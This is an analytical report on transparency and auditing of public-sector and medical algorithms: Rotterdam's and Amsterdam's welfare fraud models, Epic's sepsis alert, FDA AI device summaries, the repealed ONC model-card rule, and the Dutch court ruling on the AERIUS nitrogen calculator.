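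Braun, Constantaras and colleagues explain in *Suspicion Machines Methodology* that it took nearly two years to get everything. Rotterdam first sent the source code, a list of the input variables and their importance, evaluations of the model's performance, and a handbook for its data scientists. In autumn 2022 it agreed to hand over the trained model.

Rotterdam refused to release the training data because of privacy concerns. Instead it sent a web page with charts showing the distribution of each variable. The page's source code contained the individual records behind the charts, though without names, phone numbers or postcodes. The city said this "should not have happened" and asked the journalists to delete the data. The journalists restricted access to it, used it for their tests and planned to delete it after publication.

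### Changing one attribute at a time

The model had 315 inputs, including age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. It gave each person a score between 0 and 1 by combining the results of 500 decision trees, each of which applied up to nine tests to the person's data. The effect of any one input depended on the others, so nobody could work it out just by reading the code.

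Braun and colleagues first compared real groups in the training data, such as men and women. A difference between these groups does not show that gender itself affects the score, because the groups might also differ in other ways, such as age. For the second test, they made two copies of the data, changing everyone to a man in one and to a woman in the other. They left all the other inputs alone and ran both copies through the model, so any difference between a person's two scores could come only from the gender input. They counted the top tenth of scores as high-risk, as the city's own code did.

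| Change to everyone in the data | Effect on the chance of a high-risk score |
|---|---|
| From male to female | 1.25 times as likely |
| From strong to poor Dutch | About 2.2 times as likely |
| From a single Dutch man to a migrant mother | More than five times as likely |

The last row changes several attributes at once. The two kinds of test could give quite different results. For example, parents made up about 1.7 times their expected share of the high-risk group, but when the journalists changed the data to make everyone a parent of one child, the factor was only 1.09. Most of the difference therefore came from other circumstances that often go with having children, such as a past relationship.

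Being young raised the score more than gender or parenthood did. Changing age alone could move the average score from 0.45 to 0.559. But the training data included only 52 people under 27, while a representative sample of the same size would have included about 880.

The model was also inaccurate. Rotterdam's internal evaluation found it 50% better than choosing people at random. In a random sample, investigators had found that about 21% of people had broken a rule. If the evaluation used the same measure, about 31.5% (21% × 1.5) of the people the model flagged would have broken a rule, and roughly two-thirds would have done nothing wrong. Margaret Mitchell, who helped to invent model cards, told the journalists that the model's performance was "essentially random guessing".

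Braun and colleagues could not compare error rates between groups because the leaked records did not show which people had broken the rules. A group might have had higher scores because its members broke the rules more often, or because the city had investigated them more often in the past. The result for gender was less stable than the rest. In an artificial dataset that the team built to check its results, men were slightly more likely than women to be flagged overall, though changing a person's gender to female still raised the score.

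In the version of its story carried by the Rainforest Journalism Fund, WIRED concluded that the system discriminated by ethnicity. This conclusion relies on language as a stand-in for ethnicity. The Dutch human rights institute similarly regards selecting people by language as indirect discrimination. Rotterdam accepted the overall findings and agreed that its language variables had been an unacceptable proxy for migrant background, but it would not share details of the replacement model it was developing.

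### What the documents alone would have shown

With only the first set of documents, an outsider could have learned that the model used language skills and comments on appearance, that age was its most important input, and that it performed little better than chance. The source code also contained a script for testing whether the model flagged some groups too often. The handbook did not mention this script, and Rotterdam confirmed that the city had never used it.

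These facts were enough to cast doubt on the model, but not to measure its effects. A ranking of variables by importance shows that age affects the score, but not whether being younger or older raises it. With the trained model, an outsider can invent a person, change one attribute and see how the score changes. With the leaked records, outsiders could run this test on thousands of realistic profiles and count how many would cross the high-risk threshold.

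### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam released documents and code for its own welfare model, Smart Check, almost as soon as the journalists asked for them in early 2023. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains that the city was willing because it had worked hard to make the model transparent and fair, and wanted to use it to investigate fewer applicants while finding a higher share of applications to reject.

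Smart Check screened new welfare applications, a job caseworkers had done before. Its 15 inputs did not include gender, nationality or ethnic background, and it used a type of algorithm designed to let staff see how each input affects the score. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator.

The city then had to decide what counted as fair. The results for the first version of the model show why this was hard.

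| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| Wrong flags as a share of all applicants | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Share flagged among applicants with nothing to investigate | 25.86% | 43.88% |

The model treated Dutch applicants worse on the second measure and non-Dutch applicants worse on the others. These figures imply that reviewers judged about 47% of the Dutch applications and 60% of the non-Dutch ones worth investigating. When the underlying rates differ like this, an imperfect model cannot treat both groups equally on every measure. The city chose the third measure to spread the burden of mistaken investigations evenly. DWP's model would do badly by that standard, since it referred legitimate requests from non-UK nationals more than twice as often as those from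 UK nationals.

Amsterdam first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts reviewed the flagged applications again, with no consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one. The caseworkers had different biases. They were more likely to wrongly investigate women than men, and less likely to wrongly investigate non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones.

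To correct the model, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases worth investigating, it gave more weight to Western applicants and less to non-Western ones, and it did the reverse among the other cases. This removed most of the gap in how often the model wrongly flagged the two groups. However, the gap between parents and non-parents grew, because the correction had not taken parental status into account.

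The city used the corrected model on all new applications from June to August 2023. The bias had reversed, and the model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. Women were 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged than men. The model also led to more investigations, but the share that found a problem hardly improved. In late November 2023, the city announced that it would stop using the model.

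A higher threshold would probably have reduced the number of investigations. More than half of the training cases were worth investigating, but caseworkers had normally flagged only about 7% of people, so the model was likely to flag too many. Lighthouse Reports did not establish why the bias reversed.

According to an account carried by the Rainforest Journalism Fund, de Koning saw Smart Check as progress towards a fairer system, while de Zwart thought that no technical change could remove the risk to welfare recipients' rights. The pilot cannot settle that disagreement, but it shows that good documentation and careful tests before launch did not guarantee a fair model, and that the city noticed the failure because it kept testing.

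### Gaming and privacy

Authorities often argue that publishing how a fraud model works would help fraudsters avoid it. In a parliamentary answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Universal Credit*, a UK minister gave this reason for having no plans to publish details of the Advances model. The National Audit Office also accepts that DWP has to balance transparency against the risk of tipping off fraudsters, according to UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning*.

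This risk is greater when applicants control the inputs. In Rotterdam, many of the inputs were facts such as age, or came from the city's records, so a recipient could do little to change them. Someone who requests an advance with false details can choose what to enter, and DWP often pays on the same day. DWP therefore has a better case for secrecy than Rotterdam would have had, at least for the list of inputs and their weights. That does not explain why it withholds the version number or how much training data it used. The UK's transparency policy advises departments, in most such cases, to give a broader description instead of leaving out the information.

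DWP has also been too cautious before. It once declined to publish a fairness analysis because this would "allow fraudsters to understand how the model operates", according to *DWP’s annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered* by the legal charity Public Law Project. The charity later obtained an 11-page analysis through a freedom-of-information request. The analysis showed disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. DWP then published the 2025 assessment itself. Results by group give fraudsters some clues, such as which claimants the model refers least often, but DWP evidently came to accept that risk.

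The model's direct savings are fairly small. In a letter to MPs, DWP put them at less than £5 million over three years. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* reports about 2,300 correct referrals a year, equal to less than 0.2% of the advances paid in 2024–25. The model may also deter attempted fraud, which these figures would not capture.

The Dutch disclosures cannot show whether publishing details leads people to game a model, because both models were out of use by the time the details became public. Rotterdam's accidental release did, however, breach people's privacy. A record with 315 facts about someone's health, relationships and finances could identify that person even without a name, and the people in the data had not agreed to let journalists see their records.

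Amsterdam's method protected privacy better. The journalists designed the tests, and the city ran them on its own computers and returned only totals for broad groups, such as men and women or parents and non-parents. These totals included the outcomes of the investigations, so Lighthouse Reports could compare error rates, which it could not do with Rotterdam's leaked records.

The journalists had to trust the city, which could have sent false numbers. Lighthouse Reports saw no sign of this, and the results largely matched the city's internal reports. But Amsterdam could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results, and the differences were too large to be rounding errors. An independent body that ran the tests on the city's data could reduce the need for trust without releasing anyone's records.

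Both cities also risked less than most by disclosing their records. Amsterdam was proud of its preparations, and Rotterdam had already stopped using its model. An agency that still depends on a weak model has more reason to refuse disclosure and may release the details only if forced, as when a Dutch court ordered the government to explain the software behind automated permits.

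## Hospital software: the Epic sepsis alert and the files on medical AI devices

Epic Systems, which sells the software many hospitals use to keep patient records, developed a model that warns of sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals installed the model before independent researchers had published a large test of it. When researchers at the University of Michigan tested it on their own hospital's patients, it missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases.

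Sepsis develops when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. It accounts for about 1.7 million adult hospital stays a year in the United States, and each hour's delay in treatment is associated with a 4% increase in mortality, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026). An early warning could save lives, but false alarms take up nurses' time, and staff who receive many of them may start to ignore the alerts.

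Epic's model reads data such as vital signs and laboratory results from the patient's record and calculates a risk score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. If the score reaches the threshold the hospital has chosen, the software alerts the staff. Epic released the first version in 2018. It ran inside software hospitals already used, which probably helped it spread. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) notes that health systems commonly adopt sepsis tools without testing them on their own patients.

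### The Michigan test of version 1

The Michigan team published its results in 2021 as *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. The researchers checked the model's scores against sepsis cases in 38,455 hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019. They counted a score of 6 or more as an alert, a threshold within the range Epic recommended.

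| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases, or 67%. It flagged 18% of all stays, but only 12% of those involved sepsis, so staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with the condition. Doctors had already recognised many of the 843 cases the model caught, and only 183 of those patients had not received antibiotics promptly.

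Epic had reported an area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) between 0.76 and 0.83, while the Michigan researchers measured 0.63. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUROC of 1.

Epic replied that hospitals need to tune the model before they use it, which the researchers had not done, and that its customers could see the formula and the inputs. The lack of tuning does not explain the low AUROC. Version 1 had fixed weights, so hospitals could tune only the threshold, which does not affect the AUROC. Epic disclosed the formula and inputs to customers confidentially, which did not help patients or researchers elsewhere.

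The Michigan study covered one academic medical centre, and the model did better at some other hospitals. Later tests by outsiders produced AUROCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026). Wong and colleagues cite unfavourable results including Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues' *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (2024), which tested the model in two county emergency departments.

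### What would have warned the hospitals

Wong and colleagues give three likely reasons for the gap between Epic's results and everyone else's. Three different documents could have revealed them, one for each reason.

First, the model used antibiotics as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so part of the model's apparent predictive ability came from the doctor's judgement. A model card that listed the inputs would have let a hospital notice this. Epic said its customers could see the inputs. If so, some of them could have noticed it anyway, but they had no published analysis showing how much it mattered.

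Epic had also trained and tested the model against a definition of sepsis that was not based on clinical criteria. Billing codes, for example, show what a hospital charged for, which can differ from what illness the patient had and when it began. An evaluation report should define the outcome the model predicts. The third likely reason is that the model did not transfer well between hospitals. A datasheet on the original patients, along with test results from other sites, would have helped to show this.

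A card with only Epic's AUROC would have done more harm than good, because it would have reassured hospitals with a figure that many of them could not reproduce. Hospitals needed either an independent test or enough detail about the inputs and the definition of sepsis to question that figure.

### Version 2 at four health systems

Epic released a second version of its sepsis alert in November 2022. It uses a different type of algorithm, a large set of decision trees, and Epic trained it on a clinical definition of sepsis. Hospitals can retrain it on data from their own past patients.

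In February 2026, more than three years after the new version became available, Wong and colleagues published the first large test of it at several health systems. They used data from 227,091 hospital encounters, including emergency visits. To compare false alarms, they chose the threshold at each site that caught 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis.

| Health system | AUROC | Threshold score | Share of flagged patients with sepsis | Sepsis cases left out of the analysis |
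|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30.1% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15.4% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 9.8% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20.0% |

Version 2 performed better than version 1 at every site. On the same patients, version 1's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and between 7% and 14% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Version 2's results agree fairly well with Epic's own AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.86 from three other tests. However, Wong and colleagues cite a Microsoft Teams meeting with two people from Epic for those figures, a source readers cannot look up.

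A hospital cannot simply copy another's alert threshold. At Emory, a threshold of 37 caught 60% of sepsis cases. Michigan's hospital had to lower the threshold to 14 to catch the same share, so Emory's setting would have missed many more patients there.

The last column of the table matters just as much. The model's scores are unreliable during the first hour without a blood count result, and on Epic's advice the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour and had no such result. This removed 30.1% of the cases at Michigan. The model caught 60% of the rest, or about 42% of all cases. A hospital that read only the 60% figure would considerably overestimate the share of cases the model catches.

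The number of false alarms also depends on how researchers count them. Half of Michigan's patients received at least 93 scores during their stay. If each patient counts once, staff there would assess about eight flagged patients for every one with sepsis. If every high score counts as an alert, and an alert is correct only when the patient develops sepsis within 12 hours, staff would handle 35 alerts for each correct one. The number was between 21 and 26 at the other three sites. Silencing repeated alerts for a few hours reduces the workload but does not make the alerts more accurate.

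Wong and colleagues found no major differences in performance by age, sex, race or ethnicity beyond those expected from each group's rate of sepsis. They list several limits on their results. All four health systems had retrained the model, so the figures may not hold for hospitals that don't. The alerts were also live, so they could have prompted doctors to order antibiotics and cultures. Because those orders are part of the definition of sepsis, this would have made the model look more accurate. The rate of sepsis did not rise after the hospitals switched versions, which makes a large effect less likely. The study was not designed to show whether the alerts save lives.

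According to Epic, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2 by August 2025. More than 100 organisations were still using version 1, four years after the Michigan study reported poor results for it.

### Public summaries of AI medical devices

Medical devices have public documents that much hospital software lacks. For instance, a company usually needs permission from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell AI software that finds tumours on scans. The FDA then publishes a summary, but most of the company's application stays confidential. *The fairness paradox in public regulatory summaries* (Lui and Wang, 2026) describes these summaries as among the few regulatory documents that hospitals, patient advocates and researchers can routinely read.

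The type of summary depends on the route to market. Most AI devices take the 510(k) route, in which the company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The summary names the older device, compares the two, and describes the new device's intended use and the tests that support the comparison. New kinds of device with low or moderate risk can take the De Novo route. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, for which the FDA publishes a summary of the safety and effectiveness evidence.

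In *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025) checked what was reported for 691 devices. They found no reported study design for 323 (46.7%), no training data size for more than half, and no patient demographics for 660 (95.5%). That left only 31 devices with any information an auditor could use to see which groups the data represented. Of all 691 devices, six had data from randomised trials and three had results on patient outcomes such as survival.

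Newer summaries are somewhat better. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* covers the 168 devices authorised in 2024. Of their summaries, 15.5% gave patients' race or ethnicity, which the researchers consider an improvement on earlier years. Fewer than one in five gave complete figures for both sensitivity (another name for recall) and specificity (the share of healthy patients the device correctly clears). A hospital needs both to estimate how many cases the device will miss and how many false alarms it will raise.

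In the same study, a predetermined change control plan, in which a company tells the FDA in advance how it intends to update a model, was reported for only 16.7% of the devices. An auditor would also need to know which of the changes described in the plan the company made, and whether it made any others.

A company may have given the FDA results that the device's summary omits, but other searches also suggest that evidence on patient outcomes is scarce. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* is a census of devices authorised up to December 2025. Researchers searched the medical literature and followed links from the FDA's summaries to registered trials. They could have missed registered trials that the summaries didn't link to, but even if they missed several, very few of the devices would have evidence that they make patients healthier.

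Lui and Wang suggest, as a hypothesis for others to test, that a summary can be full of technical detail and still give outsiders little help in assessing a device's fairness. This fits the figures on demographics, since a summary can describe how a device resembles its predecessor without including any information about the patients in the test.

### The source-attribute rule

Many predictive tools in hospital record software do not go through FDA device review, so they have no such summary. A different federal rule covered them from January 2025. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, certifies record software. Certification is formally voluntary, but hospitals need certified software to take part fully in some Medicare programmes. Healthcare Finance News' *HHS finalizes interoperability, algorithm transparency final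 rule* reports that certified software supports care at more than 96% of hospitals.

Under a rule that ONC completed in December 2023, developers had to provide "source attributes" for any predictive tool they supplied as part of certified software. There were 31 of these, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a commentary on AI in health care. They included:

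- who developed the tool and who paid for it
- its intended use, the patients it was for, and uses outside its scope
- descriptions of the training and test data
- how the developer had validated the tool, and how well it performed
- known risks and limits
- how the developer would maintain and monitor it

HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) also lists, among the attributes, release and revision dates and whether the tool used particular demographic data, such as race. Together, the attributes covered most of what an auditor needs to know before a tool goes into use. Developers also had to manage their tools' risks, including worsening performance over time.

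The developer had to describe the attributes in plain language and let users reach them from within the software, directly or through a link. The rule gave this access to "a limited set of identified users", as Healthcare Dive put it. A doctor or a hospital's safety team could therefore read about a sepsis model's training data, but a patient or a researcher at a hospital that used different software had no right to do so.

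### Repeal in 2026

On 29 December 2025, ONC published a proposal to remove 34 of the 60 requirements for certified software and revise seven. According to ONC's summary of the proposal, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, one revision would "fully remove" what ONC called the AI model card requirements.

ONC released the final rule on 26 October 2026. It reduced the number of removals from 34 to 14 but still repealed the model cards. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports that the rule also ends the duties to manage risks and keep the source attributes up to date. The rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, GAO's review of the rule's procedure. The source-attribute duty will have lasted just under two years by then.

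ONC argues that clinicians rarely opened the model cards while treating patients, that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety is a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination in health care. The law firm Reed Smith notes that the proposal also cited the White House's policy of reducing AI regulation. ONC's final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), adds that lower barriers to certification will bring in more developers and give hospitals more choice.

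ONC's savings estimates don't show what the model cards alone cost. ONC estimates savings from the whole rule at a present value of $1.55 billion, or about $108 million a year. Its *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Information Session* (2026) gave an average saving of 4,000 hours per developer in the first year, roughly the work of two full-time employees, for the original proposal with its 34 removals.

The EHR Association (2026), the developers' trade body, welcomed several parts of the final rule and said that ONC had adopted a number of its recommendations. Its statement does not mention the model cards, so it gives little indication of how burdensome they were.

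Most commenters on this part of the proposal opposed it, according to Nonalgorithmic. Some argued that ONC had chosen the wrong audience, because a doctor on a night shift has no time to study a model's training data, but the hospital's software buyers and the committee that approves AI tools do. In a letter to ONC, the California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared the cards to nutrition labels. A canteen's buyer may likewise read those labels even if the diners never do.

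This is the stronger argument. If clinicians do not open the cards, that is a reason to stop requiring developers to display them at the bedside. ONC could have dropped the display requirement, sparing developers the work of building and maintaining the screens, and still required them to give each hospital the same information in a document.

The argument that other rules make the source attributes redundant is also weak. Many of the tools fall outside the FDA's review, and the FDA's summaries often omit the facts that the source attributes covered. The discrimination rule puts duties on hospitals and other providers, who need to know a model's inputs to tell whether it might discriminate. Without the source attributes, they will have to get that information from the developer some other way.

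One weakness of the cards is that developers wrote them. If the same rule had applied in 2018, Epic could have reported its AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for version 1, and hospitals would still have needed an outside test to learn that the model performed much worse elsewhere.

### What hospitals can do without the rule

Hospitals can still ask for the source attributes in their contracts, as Nonalgorithmic recommends, and ask again whenever the developer updates the model. A large hospital group has much more leverage to insist on this than a small rural hospital that depends on one supplier.

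Small hospitals will also find it harder to follow Wong and colleagues' advice to test a model themselves. The four health systems in their study each had more than 1,300 sepsis cases. Suppose a small hospital has 100 cases a year and its model catches 60 of them. The 95% confidence interval for the share caught would run from about 50% to 70%, so after a year the hospital could not tell a mediocre model from a fairly good one. It would have to rely on tests from elsewhere, and on documents that show whether those tests involved similar patients and the same version of the model.

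Nonalgorithmic also advises hospitals to record how often staff override an AI tool, and cites a Medicare pilot to show what such records can reveal. In the pilot, AI systems help decide whether Medicare will cover certain treatments in six states. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the share rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed the rest. The clinicians therefore approved 58% of the requests that the AI had not. The agency that runs Medicare had also sent compliance demands to four of the six AI suppliers without announcing it. The public learned of this because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the records.

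## The Dutch nitrogen calculator: a court orders publication

The Electronic Frontier Foundation had to sue to see records of Medicare's AI pilot. In the Netherlands, a court ruled in 2017 that ministers must publish the reasoning behind the government's nitrogen calculator without waiting for a request, because people could not otherwise challenge the permits that depended on it.

Dutch authorities use software called AERIUS to calculate how much nitrogen a farm, road or factory will deposit on protected nature. The result helps determine whether the project gets a permit. Livestock farming is the largest Dutch source of this nitrogen, mostly as ammonia. When the programme behind the court case began in 2015, 118 of the country's 162 Natura 2000 areas, which EU law protects, were receiving too much nitrogen.

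AERIUS uses fixed rules and a physical model of how pollution spreads through the air rather than machine learning. It still raises the same legal problem as a hiring tool or a fraud model, because its result largely settles a decision and the people who want to contest that decision cannot see how the result came about.

### One farm's permit

In December 2015, the province of Noord-Brabant granted permits to six livestock farms. One was a new farm in Deurne with 300 dairy cows, 70 young cattle and 320 pigs. These figures come from the Raad van State (2017), or Council of State, the highest Dutch court for such permits.

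| Step | The farm in Deurne | What an objector would need |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions | 3,572 kg of ammonia a year | Animal numbers, barn types and emission factors |
| Dispersion | The model spreads the ammonia over the surrounding area | The model's equations and version, weather and land-use data |
| Deposition per hexagon | Up to 2.99 mol more per hectare a year on a protected bog | Results for each hexagon and their margin of error |
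| Threshold | Above the limit | The calculations behind the limit |
| Decision | The province granted the permit | The forecasts of how much nitrogen the area could take |

The first step is multiplication. An emission factor is the amount of ammonia one animal gives off per year in a given type of barn. Provincie Flevoland released an AERIUS annex for another farm, which kept five groups of pigs:

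8,170 × 0.21 + 400 × 2.5 + 1,630 × 1.3 + 2 × 1.7 + 4,188 × 0.9 = 8,607.3 kg a year

The last group lived in a barn with an air scrubber rated to remove 70% of the ammonia. If the scrubber were off, those pigs would emit 3 kg each instead of 0.9. An objector therefore needs to know both the official factor and how the barn operates in practice. Opponents of the Noord-Brabant permits cited a 2013 report on inspections in 2011 and 2012, according to which 59% of farms had broken the rules on scrubbers.

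AERIUS then calculates where the nitrogen lands. It divides protected areas into hexagons of one hectare and gives a result for each in mol (1 mol of nitrogen is 14 grams). The farm in Deurne would add at most about 42 grams per hectare a year, or 0.16% of the national average deposition in 2012.

Small additions mattered because of the Programma Aanpak Stikstof (PAS), the national nitrogen programme that began in July 2015. The government expected nitrogen deposition to fall and reserved part of the expected reduction for new activity. A project that stayed below the limit, normally 1 mol, needed no permit. Above the limit, a province could grant a permit by allocating some of that reserve, as it did for Deurne. The province relied on the programme's general assessment instead of studying the farm's effect on the bog separately. An objector therefore most needed the national forecasts, which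 did not mention the farm.

### The ruling of 17 May 2017

Werkgroep Behoud de Peel, a conservation group, appealed against all six permits, arguing in part that outsiders could hardly examine the forecasts and calculations behind the programme. The government had already put AERIUS online for anyone to use, along with 190 factsheets describing its methods and data.

In its ruling (ECLI:NL:RVS:2017:1259), the court accepted that AERIUS made permit decisions more efficient by partly automating them. But it saw a risk that objectors would face a "black box". If they could not check the basis of a decision, they would be in an unequal position against the authority that made it.

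The court therefore required the responsible ministers to publish their choices, data and assumptions in full, in time and on their own initiative, in a form that others could use. It said they had to publish enough for outsiders to assess the material, or have someone assess it for them, and dispute it with reasons, and for a judge to review whether the decision is lawful.

Each part of the duty has practical consequences. The province defended one assumption about manure with an expert opinion from February 2016, which the court noted was two months after the permits were granted. The requirement to publish without being asked goes beyond freedom-of-information law, under which journalists needed nearly two years to get Rotterdam's welfare model. The duty also fell on the national ministers, although the permits at stake were the province's, so a deployer could lose a decision in court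 because the developer had explained too little.

### What the factsheets left out

For example, forecasters had estimated how much three of the programme's measures would cut ammonia by 2020. The government counted on smaller cuts by 2021, in case the measures achieved less than forecast.

| Measure | Forecast cut, kilotons a year | Cut the programme relied on |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter standards for barns | 2.1 | 1.4 |
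| Stricter rules for spreading manure | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Voluntary changes to feed and management | 9.5 | 3.0 |
| Official total | 13.4 | 6.4 |

The separate forecasts add up to 13.8, not 13.4, perhaps because the measures overlap. The court found nothing in the documents or the hearing that explained why the seemingly generous margin of 7 kilotons was large enough. Most of that margin came from voluntary measures that nobody could enforce. The margin for manure was only 0.2 kilotons, and one of the two manure rules had not taken effect on the planned date.

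The court found similar gaps elsewhere. About four-fifths of the expected fall in deposition to 2030 would come from existing policies and cleaner technology, not from the programme. The concentration of ammonia in the air had not fallen since 2000, even though calculated emissions had. The province said the forecast allowed for this, but no document explained how. Another factsheet gave percentages for farms expected to close without the supporting evidence.

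Publishing all of AERIUS's code would not have filled these gaps, because they concerned people's reasons for choosing particular numbers. RIVM, the national institute that manages AERIUS, found the same weakness in a separate check. The software worked correctly, but some policy decisions to use higher emissions than in other policy areas had no recorded justification.

The court told the ministers to justify the margins and release the calculations behind the threshold. It left the permits in force for the time being and thought the government could probably fix the faults.

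### Later rulings and other software

The programme ended two years later for a different reason. The Council of State had asked the EU's Court of Justice, among other things, whether an authority could count the benefits of nature measures that had not yet taken effect. In May 2019, after the court answered, the Council ruled that granting permits under the programme breached the EU's Habitats Directive. Better documentation could not have fixed that breach. The law still requires the use of AERIUS for nitrogen calculations.

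The 2017 ruling's section on publication attracted little notice at first. In *Geautomatiseerde besluitvorming in het omgevingsrecht*, Benhadi (2019) wrote that legal scholars had been wrong to ignore it and examined what it meant for partly automated decisions in environmental law.

The court's reasoning could extend to machine learning, because an objector's disadvantage does not depend on the type of software. For Amsterdam's Smart Check, the choices to be disclosed would include the score above which an application went to an investigator, and the data would include the past cases used in training. But a learned model may require more disclosure than AERIUS. An expert can dispute a dispersion model's treatment of wind or rain on physical grounds, whereas the 500 decision trees in Rotterdam's model did not represent physical processes, and the journalists needed the trained model itself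 to measure its effects.

The court imposed the duty "in this case", and nature law sets an unusually high standard, since an authority must be certain that a project will not harm a protected area. Another court might require less in a field where the law allows more doubt.

### The Hordijk committee

When the 2019 ruling stopped permits across the country, farming and building organisations protested, and farmers' groups pressed long-standing questions about how officials measured and calculated nitrogen. Parliament asked for a scientific review, and the agriculture minister appointed the Adviescollege Meten en Berekenen Stikstof, usually called the Hordijk committee. In March 2020 the committee reported that the data, methods and models were of sufficient to good quality.

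The committee's final report, *Meer meten, robuuster rekenen* (Adviescollege Meten en Berekenen Stikstof, 2020), was much more critical of AERIUS Calculator, the part used for permits. The committee judged the calculator unfit for that purpose, though it still considered the Dutch models suitable for national calculations.

First, the uncertainty in a project's result for a single hexagon was many times larger than the threshold used to judge that result, so the calculator's output seemed more certain than it was. The committee recommended calculating deposition for clusters of hexagons with the same type of habitat, which would require less spatial detail from the model.

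Second, AERIUS treated sectors unequally. It used one model for roads and another for barns, and it ignored nitrogen from roads beyond 5 km but still counted nitrogen from barns beyond that distance.

Publication only partly explains this review. The committee put questions to RIVM, the ministries and the provinces, so it did not have to rely on public documents. But it looked at AERIUS in more detail partly because its advisory group, which included farmers, builders and environmentalists, reported that users had many questions about the calculator's detailed results. Users could hardly have had those questions if they had never seen the software.

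The government has since removed part of the inequality. Since January 2022, AERIUS has calculated deposition up to 25 km from every source, although it still uses a separate model for the first 5 km from a road. The committee also recommended using satellite measurements to check the models.

### The dispute over tiny amounts

The 2019 ruling made the first criticism more pressing. De Vries reports in *Onderbouwing van een ondergrens voor depositie bijdrage van stikstof op natuurterreinen* that the limit for permits dropped from 1 mol to 0.005 mol per hectare a year, or about 0.07 grams. This is the smallest amount AERIUS does not round down to zero.

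Arthur Petersen of University College London proposed raising this floor 200-fold, to 1 mol, arguing that below that level nobody can establish a causal link between a particular source and the deposition. PBL (2025), the Dutch environmental assessment agency, found the proposal reasonably to well argued within the existing legal framework.

The Council of State's advisory division, which is separate from its judges, was less convinced. It replied that deposition too small to measure can still exist, and that a model can still estimate it (Raad van State, 2025). The division considered AERIUS the best available method, even for individual projects, and noted that the judges had continued to accept it. It warned that a floor of 1 mol would be legally vulnerable and that only a credible nature restoration programme could make any such floor defensible.

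Both sides have a point, because estimates that are poor for a single farm can still be useful when added across many. Suppose 100 projects each add 0.1 mol to the same hectare, and the typical error in each estimate is also 0.1 mol, so no single estimate is reliable. If the errors are independent, the total is 10 mol with a typical error of only 1 mol. Errors that all the estimates share, such as those from an emission factor that is too low, would not cancel out. A higher floor would exempt all 100 projects, and the bog would still receive the 10 mol.

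The question was still open in late 2026. Backes and Petersen (2026), in *Reflectie over de (juridische) noodzaak van flankerend beleid*, again described serious doubts about using AERIUS for such small amounts, though Petersen was defending his own proposal. According to Nieuws.nl's *Kabinet* (2026), the government planned in June to allow small emissions again by the end of 2027. In November, it brought the date for a higher floor forward to 1 July 2027.

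The announcement, Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet legt stikstofaanpak vast en zet steun voor boeren klaar* (2026), requires the government first to finalise its nitrogen targets and measures, and to adopt formal rules for the zones around vulnerable nature and for preventing regional increases in deposition. The government also proposed replacing the legal deposition targets with emission targets for each sector. Permits would still depend on calculated deposition, so the dispute over AERIUS would continue even if parliament passed the bill.

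### Farmers who cannot run the model

A farmer with no training in atmospheric science can still run the basic calculation, because RIVM's *AERIUS® Calculator* is free to use online. RIVM also publishes handbooks and a report on each yearly update. For the 2025 version, for example, it explained that it now classifies mobile machinery by type of machine instead of by sector. An objector can therefore find out which version produced a result and what has changed since, which DWP does not allow for its fraud model. But few farmers could judge from these documents whether the model handles wind correctly. It is also unclear how much of this openness is due to the 2017 ruling, because the government was already publishing factsheets.

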